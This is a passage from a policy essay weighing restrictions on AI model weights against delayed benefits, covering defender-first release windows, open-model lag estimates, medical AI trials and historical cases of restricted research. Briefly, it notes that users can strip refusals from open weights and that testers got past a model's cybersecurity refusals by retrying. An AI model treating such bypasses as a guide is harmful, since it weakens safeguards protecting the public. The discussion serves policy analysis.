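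If a hostile state already has an equally good model, restricting this one doesn't reduce what the state can do, but it may still leave defenders without tools they need. The restriction is then justified only if it prevents enough other harm.

Much of that other harm would come from opportunists, people who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but wouldn't steal one or build their own. They often have no substitute, so λ is close to zero for them and the restriction denies them nearly all of the capability. This is the strongest part of the case for restriction in Commey's model. He assumes that hosted or vetted access allows only 4% of the opportunistic misuse that almost unrestricted weights would.

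Models with published weights can have some protection too. Sophisticated users can remove a model's trained-in refusals, but others may not bother. The baseline assumption is that refusals prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse, which may be too high for some models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times, which anyone can do.

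### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can give a model to selected defenders before publishing its weights. During this defender-first window, the defenders try to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them.

Having the model protects nobody until the repairs are in place. Commey assumes that defenders finish at a random time, with rate μ a year, and that the developer publishes after τ years. The head start works if defenders finish before the adversaries find a substitute and before publication. The probability of this is

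μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The first factor is the chance, assuming publication never happens, that defenders finish before adversaries find a substitute. The second factor accounts for the publication date.

Suppose defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries take three months (λS = 4), and the window lasts one year. The first factor is 0.5/4.5, or about 0.111, and the second is about 0.99, so the head start works about 11% of the time. Extending the window would hardly help, because even with no time limit the head start would work only about 11.1% of the time.

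With the baseline values, μ = 2.5 and λS = 0.95, a one-year window works about 70% of the time. Both windows last a year, so people learn very little from an announcement that defenders will have "a year's head start" unless they also know how fast defenders can repair things and how fast attackers can catch up.

In April 2026 Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in important software while the public had no access. Judging how well this worked requires knowing when the organisations repaired the flaws and when attackers got a comparable model. The number of flaws found is a poor measure, because attackers can still exploit a known flaw until users install the repair.

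The same applies to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for AI-assisted reports of security flaws that the White House announced on 14 July 2026. It is meant to check the reports and pass them to the organisations that need to act. Commey notes that the announcement gave no repair times. Coverage also matters, because a bank's repairs to its own systems don't protect a hospital that wasn't among the selected defenders. Commey recommends tying release to milestones such as tested repairs and protected systems.

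### Comparing four release policies

Commey also compares four complete policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time. The table gives each policy's baseline score and how often it ranked first across 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Baseline score | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then public weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
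| Public weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Hosted or vetted access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Public weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The scores are in arbitrary units, and only the differences between them matter. In the baseline, the defender-first window scores slightly higher than publishing at once with safeguards. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation, because he capped the window at two years and the result is close to that cap.

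He chose a range for each of thirteen inputs and spread the 2,048 combinations evenly across those ranges. Hosted or vetted access was best in only 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2% in the highest quarter. The share of combinations in which it was best fell from 25.3% when adversaries were in the slowest quarter at finding substitutes to 12.9% when they were in the fastest. It fell further, from 31.5% to 6.5%, as the assumed benefits of wider access grew. Knowing only how fast adversaries find substitutes is therefore far from enough to determine which policy is best.

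The share for public weights with safeguards also depended heavily on the productivity of many independent defenders, rising from 26.8% to 60.4% across the range of productivity values. If a thousand maintainers with the model would protect software that a few selected firms would never examine, excluding them gives up a lot of protection.

Hosted or vetted access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones, where it was almost level with safeguarded weights at 33.4%. None of these percentages is a probability that a policy is right. Commey says the inputs are illustrative and not estimated from data. He also assumed that wider release always brings more benefit. He considers this his most consequential structural assumption, and a reader who doubts it has little reason to accept the ranking.

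A company may restrict access more than is best for society, because hosted access brings in subscription revenue whether or not it improves security. It may also publish too readily if publishing wins it users while other people bear the harm.

### How far open models lag behind

How long a developer keeps a capability to itself depends largely on how soon someone else publishes a model that matches it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found that since January 2026 the best open models had been on average four months, or 8 ECI points, behind the best closed ones, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

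Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the four-month figure to 29 May 2026. It also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, so a general average can hide large differences between tasks. A single model's overall score is also quite uncertain. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, 151.6 points, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the average gap that the scores help measure.

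*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) gives more recent figures for how many days open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo was 177.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. One was a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. They also had no defenders trying to stop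 the attack.

The gap may not have continued to shrink. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch's result for the later GLM-5.3. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their results don't establish that the gap has grown. Both results put the gap well under a year.

These figures show how long past leads lasted, but open models may take more or less time to match today's best closed model. In April 2026, AISI saw unusually large jumps in cyber ability from two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it does not claim that open models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule.

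The lag between releases also differs from the time a particular user needs to get a working substitute. A criminal group with money and programmers may use a new open model within days, while a hospital may need months to buy equipment and get approval. Hosting companies narrow that difference for users who can send their data elsewhere. Commey warns that the published lags therefore don't provide values for λS and λD.

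If a company offered no hosted access to its model at all, rivals couldn't distil it and might take longer to catch up. The measured lags come from a period when paying customers could use most leading models, so they may be too short for a model that nobody outside the company can use.

### What happens when a substitute arrives quickly

A short lag reduces both the harm a restriction prevents and the benefits people miss. In Commey's formula, if adversaries and defenders each take four months on average to find a substitute (a rate of 3 per year), each group loses about 0.30 discounted years, instead of 0.77 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, and neither gains an advantage.

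But the two reductions needn't be equal. In the earlier publication example, the chance of harm is 10% and the first-year benefits are 5. If the harm of 100 is spread evenly over ten years, waiting a year is still better by 5, assuming perfect tests and no rival model.

If another developer will publish an equivalent model after four months whatever the company does, withholding prevents only the first four months of harm. That is 3.3 units, or 0.33 after multiplying by the 10% chance that the model is harmful. Customers miss four months of benefits, or 1.67 units, so publishing is now better by about 1.3 units. The harm prevented has fallen far more than the benefits missed, because the harm would have lasted ten years and the company was going to withhold the benefits for only one.

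Four months can still be valuable if defenders use them well. Suppose selected defenders have the model during this time, and halve all later harm if they finish their repairs before the other model appears. Assume too that they couldn't have done this if attackers had held the model from the start, and that repairs finished late prevent no harm. If the defenders are certain to finish in time, their repairs prevent another 4.8 units of expected harm, and waiting is better by 3.5 units.

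At Commey's baseline deployment rate of 2.5 a year, defenders have about a 57% chance of finishing deployment within four months, and waiting is better than publishing by 1.4. At the slow rate of 0.5 a year, the chance is only 15%, and publishing is better by 0.6. AISI similarly describes the lag as a short period in which defenders can prepare before others have today's best capabilities without the same safeguards.

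Opportunists gain more from another developer's release than Commey assumes. He counts competitors' releases as one way adversaries and defenders get substitutes, but keeps opportunistic misuse under hosted access at 4% permanently. If a competitor publishes comparable weights, opportunists can also download them or rent the model from a host. In his baseline, choosing hosted access over safeguarded weights prevents opportunistic misuse worth about 0.60 in total. If equivalent safeguarded weights become public after four months, the amount prevented falls to about 0.07.

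All of this assumes that another developer is free to publish. An effective worldwide restriction on such models could keep them from opportunists while it lasted, which no single company can do by withholding its own weights. But defenders would have no newer open model to switch to either, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on an older model or on a provider agreeing to lift its filters.

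## Deaths and illness during a delay

Hugging Face noticed the lack of a usable model as soon as the hosted ones refused its requests. Patients benefit from a model much less directly, because someone first has to build it into a tool for doctors or use it to discover a drug. Researchers then test the result, a regulator usually has to approve it, and clinics have to adopt it. A delay in access to the model causes deaths only if it also delays when patients get the tool or drug.

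### Turning months into lives

Suppose a tool would avert 100,000 deaths a year once every hospital that wants it has it. Adoption takes ten years and rises evenly, so the tool averts deaths at a rate of 10,000 a year after one year, 20,000 after two, and so on. If the whole process starts six months late, hospitals are always six months behind where they would have been, which means they avert 5,000 fewer deaths a year throughout the ten years. The total is 50,000 deaths, the same as half a year at full adoption:

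total loss = d × B

Here d is the delay in years and B is the number of deaths the tool averts each year at full adoption. The speed of adoption does not affect the total. If adoption took twenty years, hospitals would have only 2,500 more deaths a year than they would without the delay, but the gap would last twice as long.

Only 1,250 of the 50,000 deaths occur in the six months before access opens. The rest come later, although the total is already set by then. All of them result from the wait, but they don't count as a lasting loss because the delay doesn't make the tool any less useful once it arrives.

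A delay in access often delays the benefit to patients by less than the full amount the formula assumes. Pass-through is the share of the delay in access that becomes a delay in the final benefit, and the loss is d × B multiplied by that share. If a quarter of the six months passes through, the delay causes 12,500 deaths. If hospitals were waiting for something else all along, such as money or a new records system, it causes none.

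It's tempting to think that a six-month delay hardly matters for a drug that needs ten years of trials. But if a chemist designs the drug six months late, the trials start six months late and so does the treatment, so the pass-through is 100%. A long step absorbs a delay only if people can get on with it in the meantime, or if there is a queue. A company with more promising molecules than it can afford to test gains nothing from having another one six months sooner. (Pass-through can also exceed 100%, for instance when a short delay makes a team miss a yearly grant round.)

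Hospitals may also catch up. Suppose that once access opens, the yearly number of deaths averted rises by 11,000 each year instead of 10,000. After five years the hospitals are back where they would have been, so the delay causes 13,750 deaths in total instead of 50,000. Catching up is plausible if hospitals used the delay to prepare, but much less so if a shortage of trained staff limits how fast they can adopt the systems.

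Substitutes shorten the delay, d. If an equivalent open model appears after four months and users switch at once, a two-year restriction leads to only about 8,300 additional deaths in this example, assuming a pass-through of a quarter.

B is the hardest number to estimate, and it has to be an average over success and failure. According to a Goldman Sachs report described in *Must AI cure cancer?* (Faster, Please!), fewer than 10% of drug candidates that enter preclinical testing are ever approved. A molecule that would avert 100,000 deaths a year if it worked might therefore avert an average of 10,000 a year when counted at the start of testing, and a six-month delay would mean 5,000 more deaths on average. Any harm the tool does must also be subtracted from B. In one test, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health failed to send patients to emergency care in 52% of the cases that doctors judged to need it,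 according to *ChatGPT Health Missed Over Half of Medical Emergencies in AI Triage Test* (MedBound Times).

### What AI has done for patients so far

The largest trial, MASAI, was in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard way, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, software estimated the risk, sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas.

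*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that an earlier analysis found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, while radiologists had 44% less reading to do. More detection isn't necessarily better, since screening also finds cancers that would never have caused trouble. The final analysis therefore looked at interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds because the last scan missed them or because they weren't yet visible.

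*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 1.76 without it. That is 12% fewer, with an uncertainty range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to do, but did not establish a reduction. Screening with AI support caught a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%, with the same rate of false alarms.

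Nobody yet knows how many lives this saves. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a Barcelona radiologist, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the result could mean fewer deaths if others confirm it. He also noted that the trial covered one country and one AI system and did not measure long-term outcomes.

Restrictions on leading AI models would not have delayed this tool. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the software, Transpara, as a commercial neural network built to read mammograms. It needed neither open weights nor a frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its day). Even newer versions of Transpara may add little for interval cancers, where improvement matters most. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with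 a later one on past scans. The later version gave its highest risk score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 93.5% instead of 87.1%. For interval cancers the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%, so there was no gain.

The Kenyan evidence is more relevant to the dispute because it concerns a general language model. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and is not a doctor. Penda added AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, to its patient records system. It reads the notes as the officer types and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must look at a red signal before going on. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she "would have missed on any other day".

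*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits to clinical officers with and without an AI tool. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Afterwards, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the authors work for OpenAI or Penda Health, which runs the clinics.

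A randomised trial followed between April and July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) found that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, they estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, but the plausible range runs from 13 fewer to one more. The officers' notes were clearly better with the tool. Since physicians judged the quality of care from the notes, some of the improvement in both studies may be better record-keeping.

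Penda handles over 1,000 visits a day, or about 365,000 a year. If all of these resembled the visits in the trial, the tool would prevent about 1,800 treatment failures a year by the central estimate. Under the formula, a six-month delay with full pass-through would then cause about 900 failures. At the ends of the range, the same delay would cause about 2,400 failures or prevent about 180. Very few of these would be deaths. Six patients died during the trial across both groups, and its reviewers linked none of the deaths to the tool. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays would have required more than 100,000 patients.

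AI Consult needed a general model, which Penda got through OpenAI's API at about four cents a patient. It did not need open weights, though the tool works with any suitable model, so an open one could replace GPT-4o. Penda chose not to use stronger models that reason at length before answering, because an officer with a patient in the room can't wait for them. Switching off every capable hosted model would have hurt Penda, but withholding one new set of weights would not have.

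Drugs take longer. The "AI-designed" drug closest to reaching patients is zasocitinib, a daily pill for psoriasis, a chronic skin disease. According to its maker, Takeda (2026), about 70% of patients who took it in two large trials had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo and about 30% on an older pill, apremilast. Serious adverse events were more common with zasocitinib, at 3.0%, than with placebo or apremilast. *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* (BioSpace) reports that zasocitinib later beat a rival drug in a direct comparison. Takeda says the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is due to decide on it in the first quarter of 2027.

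Calling zasocitinib "designed with AI" is generous, because Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with software that simulates how molecules bind to a protein, and it was in human trials before ChatGPT existed. Psoriasis rarely kills, and injections can already clear the skin. Getting this pill six months later would mean six more months of injections or bad skin, which is a real loss but shouldn't be counted in deaths.

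Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a better test. The disease scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used its own specialised AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more on average, while those on placebo lost about 20. But each of these groups had fewer than 20 people. The first patient in the large trial that could confirm the effect received a dose on 9 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), a vendor in the field. IntuitionLabs also says that no AI-designed drug had full FDA approval by October. Insilico picked the molecule in early 2021, after about a year and a half of work, and has spent more than five years testing it since.

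According to *Faster, Please!*, Goldman Sachs puts the overall success rate of about 100 AI-developed drug candidates at 10%, compared with 6% historically. That would be a large improvement, but most of the gain is in early trials, and few of these drugs have gone much further. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 such drugs that had entered human trials by mid-2026, 60 of which had completed the first phase.

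The best evidence of benefit comes from specialised software and from a hosted general model that was no longer the strongest available. It gives little support to the claim that withholding the weights of a frontier model is causing many deaths today. But trials take years, so results published in 2026 are bound to concern older models. They don't rule out that a much more capable model would do far more, and Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating their own result as a fixed estimate.

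### Does slow adoption make delay cheap?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects will arrive over decades, however fast the models improve. People and organisations have to change how they work, and they are rightly slow to do so where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign the building and the work around them. If medicine is similar, getting access to a model a few months earlier would seem to bring very little benefit.

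Slow adoption alone doesn't reduce the harm from a delay, because the formula for that harm doesn't depend on the speed of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor's point implies less harm only if the slow steps can go ahead without the model, because the benefits are then delayed by less than access is.

A hospital can often digitise its records, settle who is liable for errors and train its staff with last year's model. Penda had kept electronic records since 2017 and had tried a rule-based system first. Officers had to press a button to use its first AI version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Korom and colleagues say the main obstacle in medical AI is "no longer better models" but putting the existing ones to use, even though some of them work for a company that sells models.

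The randomised trial suggests the same. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% and ignored it in 23%, and the panel judged their response to it unjustified in 72%. A stronger model might give even better advice, but the larger gain here would come from officers acting on the advice they already have.

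Cancer research has other obstacles. In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, the computer scientist Emma Pierson contrasts it with chess, where an AI system can play itself without limit and always see who won. Cancer data come from laboratory experiments and patients. Collecting them takes time, and researchers may not experiment freely on patients. She adds that researchers have yet to take full advantage of existing systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Marcus, in *F Cancer*, draws on an essay by the physician Emilia Javorsky to describe non-scientific obstacles. A company may drop a promising drug because it is hard to make and its patent is about to expire, as happened with tanespimycin.

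Money and patents may hold up a drug no matter when the AI arrives, but a trial that can't start without the new molecule passes the delay on in full, as the earlier example showed. Pierson's argument is strong against its intended target, the hope of a quick cure, and in particular Dario Amodei's 2024 suggestion that AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade and perhaps cut cancer deaths by 95%. It is weaker as an argument that a delay does no harm. The journalist Kelsey Piper expects progress against cancer to continue at roughly the pace of the last 40 years, according to The Argument's *Can AI Cure Cancer?* If she is right, B is modest, but the pass-through could still be high.

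Slow adoption reduces the loss in one case, when something better will replace the tool on a fixed date whether or not the tool itself is late. Suppose the replacement arrives five years from now. If adoption takes ten years, hospitals get at most halfway through it before then, and a six-month delay results in 23,750 deaths instead of 50,000. If adoption takes twenty years, the delay results in 11,875 deaths. AI models go out of date quickly, so this case may be common.

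But adoption is faster once a clinic has done the groundwork. Penda can put a new model behind the same green, yellow and red signals with little further work, so delaying a better model would affect its patients almost at once. People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms don't wait for any hospital to adopt it, although the ChatGPT Health result is a reason to doubt that they always benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about most hospitals today, but their argument applies less widely as more clinics reach Penda's position.

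### Drug approval and Golden Rice

Economists have previously tried to estimate the harm caused by delay, mostly for medicines. In 1962 Congress began to require proof that new drugs work. Before then, companies had to show only that they were safe. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman used the years before the law to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. They actually introduced fewer than half that number. He weighed the value of the missing drugs against the savings from fewer useless ones, and concluded that the law harmed patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines.

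Peltzman's critics replied that the number of new drugs was also falling for other reasons. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas checked this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the US during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, which had no comparable law for most of that time. That evidence suggests that the US law slowed innovation, but that some of the decline Peltzman blamed on it would have happened anyway.

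A later law allowed a better test. From 1992, drug companies paid the FDA fees to hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated how much sooner drugs reached the market and valued the gain to patients and producers at $14 billion to $31 billion, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also assumed that faster review caused all the harm from drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn as unsafe. Even under this extreme assumption, the loss was only 56,000 years of life.

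The life-years gained in this study were converted from dollar amounts at $100,000 each, not measured from how long patients lived. The count of harm leaves out drugs that stayed on the market despite safety problems. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later than other drugs did, which suggests that hurried reviewers missed some of them.

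Slow approval has also prevented disasters. In 1960, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, began holding up approval of the sedative thalidomide because she wasn't satisfied with the safety data. Elsewhere, more than 10,000 children were born with missing or malformed limbs and other damage after their mothers took it. The FDA counted 17 such children in the United States, where the drug had gone out only as samples. Kelsey's delay had high option value because the information that settled the matter arrived within about a year, while the drug was still off the American market. But reviewers learn much less from most delays.

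Drug approval is one of the last steps in getting a treatment to patients. The drug exists, the trials are over, and doctors are ready to prescribe it, so a delay in approval delays treatment by nearly as long. A withheld AI model is at the start of that process, so figures from the FDA debate are a poor guide to the harm from withholding one, unless the model is already part of a tool that works.

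Golden Rice falls somewhere between the two. It is genetically engineered to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. Scientists announced the first version in 2000, but no country had approved it for farmers to grow when Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman published *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* in 2014.

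Wesseler and Zilberman treated approving Golden Rice in India as an irreversible investment, which is worth making only if the expected benefits exceed the costs by a sufficient margin, as in Dixit and Pindyck's textbook. India had still not approved the rice, so they calculated how large the costs it perceived must have been to explain the delay, and got at least $199 million a year. They estimated that a decade of delay lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life in India alone.

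This method assumes that the government could have approved a finished product in any year of the delay, but for much of the decade there wasn't one. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and scientists didn't produce a much richer one until 2005. Breeders then had to cross it into varieties that farmers would want to grow, and in 2014 the International Rice Research Institute reported disappointing yields from its field trials. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that such problems had delayed the rice more than activists had.

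If suitable seed would have been ready for only three of the ten years, and the loss was spread evenly, the figure drops from 1.4 million to about 420,000. The opposition still did harm. The Philippines approved the rice for farmers in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024 after opponents sued. The seed existed by then, so a much larger share of the loss in each further year of delay is due to the opposition.

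### Are deaths from delay like deaths caused?

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer* (2026) says this reasoning is common among AI company executives and disputes its medical premise.

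Pierson writes in The Atlantic that she finds herself hoping for delays, despite her own risk of cancer and her ties to Amodei, who mentored her when she was a student. She is 35 and carries a mutation that gives her a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by the age of 40. Her mother, who also has the mutation, was diagnosed at 45. Surgeons recently removed Pierson's ovaries as a precaution. She is certain that AI will contribute to a cure, and she would cheer for more powerful systems if a cure were all they brought. But she doubts that a cure will come soon, and thinks that the other effects of such systems are arriving faster than institutions can handle them.

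Andreessen and Pierson disagree partly about facts. Andreessen's argument depends on B and the pass-through being large, but he estimates neither. Pierson thinks both are small for the cancers that threaten her, at least in the time she has. Her essay is also about slowing the creation of much more powerful AI, so someone could share her view and still want a finished model released immediately. She can accept a risk only for herself. Other people with her mutation may well choose differently, and even if all patients agreed, they could not decide for the people whom a misused model might harm.

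Even if a delay leads to 12,500 deaths, many people would give them less weight than the same number of deaths from a bioweapon, because they think killing someone is worse than letting someone die. This distinction favors withholding a model's weights much less than it first seems to, because a company that publishes them doesn't kill anyone either. If a terrorist uses the model in an attack, the terrorist does the killing and the company has made it easier, so both choices lead to deaths indirectly.

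Who withholds the aid may matter more. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argued in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993) that a person who stops giving his own aid usually lets the victim die, whereas a person who removes aid that someone else has provided may count as a killer. A company that keeps its own model to itself resembles the first person, while a government that orders a clinic to switch off a working tool looks more like the second and so needs a better reason. A ban on a model that nobody has yet turned into a treatment is harder to classify, since there is no aid to remove.

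People who care only about outcomes will reject all of this and count every death equally. They will see "a form of murder" as a distraction and compare the expected number of deaths on each side, which may include deaths from a small chance of human extinction. But even they have a reason to distrust how institutions count deaths, because regulators are pushed towards too much delay. An official who approves a drug that causes birth defects, as thalidomide did, will hear from the parents, while one who delays a good drug will hear from almost nobody, because the families of those who died usually don't know that it would have helped.

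## Research not done and habits of sharing lost

Lost research is even harder to see than deaths from delay, because researchers don't publish papers about experiments they never ran. Economists have estimated these losses by comparing research affected by a restriction with similar research that wasn't. Their cases come from genetics, wartime patents, the First World War and stem cells, where substitutes were much scarcer than in AI.

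### Late projects and abandoned ones

Suppose ten laboratories each plan a project that needs a certain AI model, and they get access to it a year late. Seven wait and then run their projects as planned. The other three give up, perhaps because a grant has run out or because the only engineer who knew how to run such models has left. The delay harms all ten projects, but only the three abandoned ones are a lasting loss.

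The loss from abandoned projects is usually smaller than their full value. If three projects would each have been worth 10, and the same people instead do three others worth 8 each, society loses 6 in total, not 30. Someone else may also have the same idea a few years later, in which case the project is only delayed. But an abandoned project leaves nothing for others to build on, and people who leave a field get out of practice.

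Delayed work and abandoned work look different in the data. Suppose one group of researchers gets access a year later than another. If its work is only delayed, its results in any year should match the other group's results from the year before. If it has permanently abandoned some projects, it should be more than a year behind.

### Work that restarted a year or more behind

In the late 1990s the publicly funded Human Genome Project and a company called Celera raced to sequence the human genome. The public project posted its data online within a day. Celera stopped in 2001 with an incomplete draft. It sold access to its data on genes the public project had not yet sequenced, and required a licence for any commercial product. Everyone knew this advantage would be short, since the public project would sequence all of these genes by 2003. Drug companies still paid $5 million to $15 million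 a year to avoid the wait.

Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, used this episode to measure how temporary control of a gene affects later research. Celera controlled 1,682 of the 27,882 genes in her data for up to two years. She compared these with 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for each gene in the public group. Laboratories were using 3.0% of the Celera genes in diagnostic tests, compared with 5.4% of the public group.

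Part of that gap would have existed whatever Celera's terms, because the public project had first targeted genes that doctors already cared about, and Celera's were less promising. After correcting for this, Williams puts the reduction at 20% to 30%. She also followed individual genes over time and found that papers about a gene became more frequent in the first year after it entered the public domain, then stayed at roughly that higher level until her data end in 2009.

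Her cleanest test uses only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier research on the genes did not predict which came first. Within a few years, scientists were publishing about as much on both groups. But they had linked a smaller share of the 2003 genes to a trait, and that group never caught up.

Williams then compared the later group in each year with the earlier group one year before, and found no significant difference. The later genes had fallen a year behind and stayed there. She calls the effect persistent, which it is, but it looks like a cost of waiting with a pass-through of 100%, much like that of the hospitals that always ran six months late. (With so few genes, she could have missed a small additional loss.)

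Celera's terms were fairly mild, which makes the size of the effect more surprising. Academics could use the data for free in non-commercial research. But one scientist told Williams that she wasn't sure whether she could share the data with her graduate students. A company that wanted a licence to develop a diagnostic test had to describe its idea to Celera, which developed tests too. Hosted AI models could discourage research in the same way, since users send their ideas to a company that may become a competitor.

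The total loss to science may be smaller than 20% to 30%, because some researchers probably worked on other genes instead. Celera may also have led to the genome being finished sooner, since the public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 after the company was founded. If Celera would not have entered the race without the prospect of selling its data, the restriction was part of what made the earlier date possible. AI companies could similarly argue that they need the revenue from restricted access to pay for their next model.

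Gross (2022) found in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* that inventions the US government kept secret during the Second World War also left a temporary gap. The Patent Office put more than 11,000 patent applications, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber, under secrecy orders that forbade the inventors to disclose them. It lifted nearly all the orders at once in November 1945, so an invention from 1940 might have stayed secret for years longer than one from 1945.

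Gross compared secret patents with others from the same year and technical class, and found that the secret ones did worse the longer they had been secret, at least for inventors without government research contracts. He estimates that secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The difference came from patents that other people filed three or four years afterwards, and it faded in later ones. He calls this a "lost generation" of follow-on invention. Inventors did eventually build on the older ideas, so whole lines of work don't seem to have vanished.

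The effect on products was also temporary. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but the difference had disappeared by 1949.

### People who move on

The inventions recovered better than some of the companies that made them. Gross compared companies and other patent holders that had most of their wartime applications in a field ordered secret with those that had few. All of them had patents in the field before the war and received at least one secrecy order there. Having all applications made secret, rather than almost none, lowered a holder's chance of patenting in the same field in 1946–50 by about 27 percentage points. In 1956–60, more than ten years after the orders ended,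 the gap was still about 25 points.

Small patent holders, with fewer than 20 patents before the war, reacted much more strongly. Their chance fell by 67 points at first and was still down 40 points in the late 1950s. Gross found no clear effect on large holders or on government research contractors. A large company could presumably move its chemists to other work and bring them back later, and a contractor still had a customer, but a small company with one line of work had neither advantage.

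This is the best evidence in any of the four cases for a lasting loss, but it has weaknesses. Some companies may have gone on inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross doubts this, because large companies would then have reacted more than small ones. Congress also extended secrecy orders to peacetime in 1951, so companies had reason to stay wary. The fields with the most secrecy were growing fast both before and after the war. If other companies took over the work, the loss to the companies that left was much greater than the loss to everyone else.

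Scientists studying human embryonic stem cells could at least keep working. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could create and study new lines with private money, but they needed a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute complained in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that this took resources from other work, and said, "I'm limiting my effort in this field."

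In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) traced the papers that cited key stem-cell discoveries made before the restriction. They compared the American share of those papers with the pattern in RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that took off at about the same time and that the restriction didn't affect. American stem-cell research fell 35% to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and American research was recovering from 2004 to 2007.

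(The comparison has a possible flaw. Any American who left stem cells for RNA interference would lower output in one field and raise it in the other, which would make the decline look too large.)

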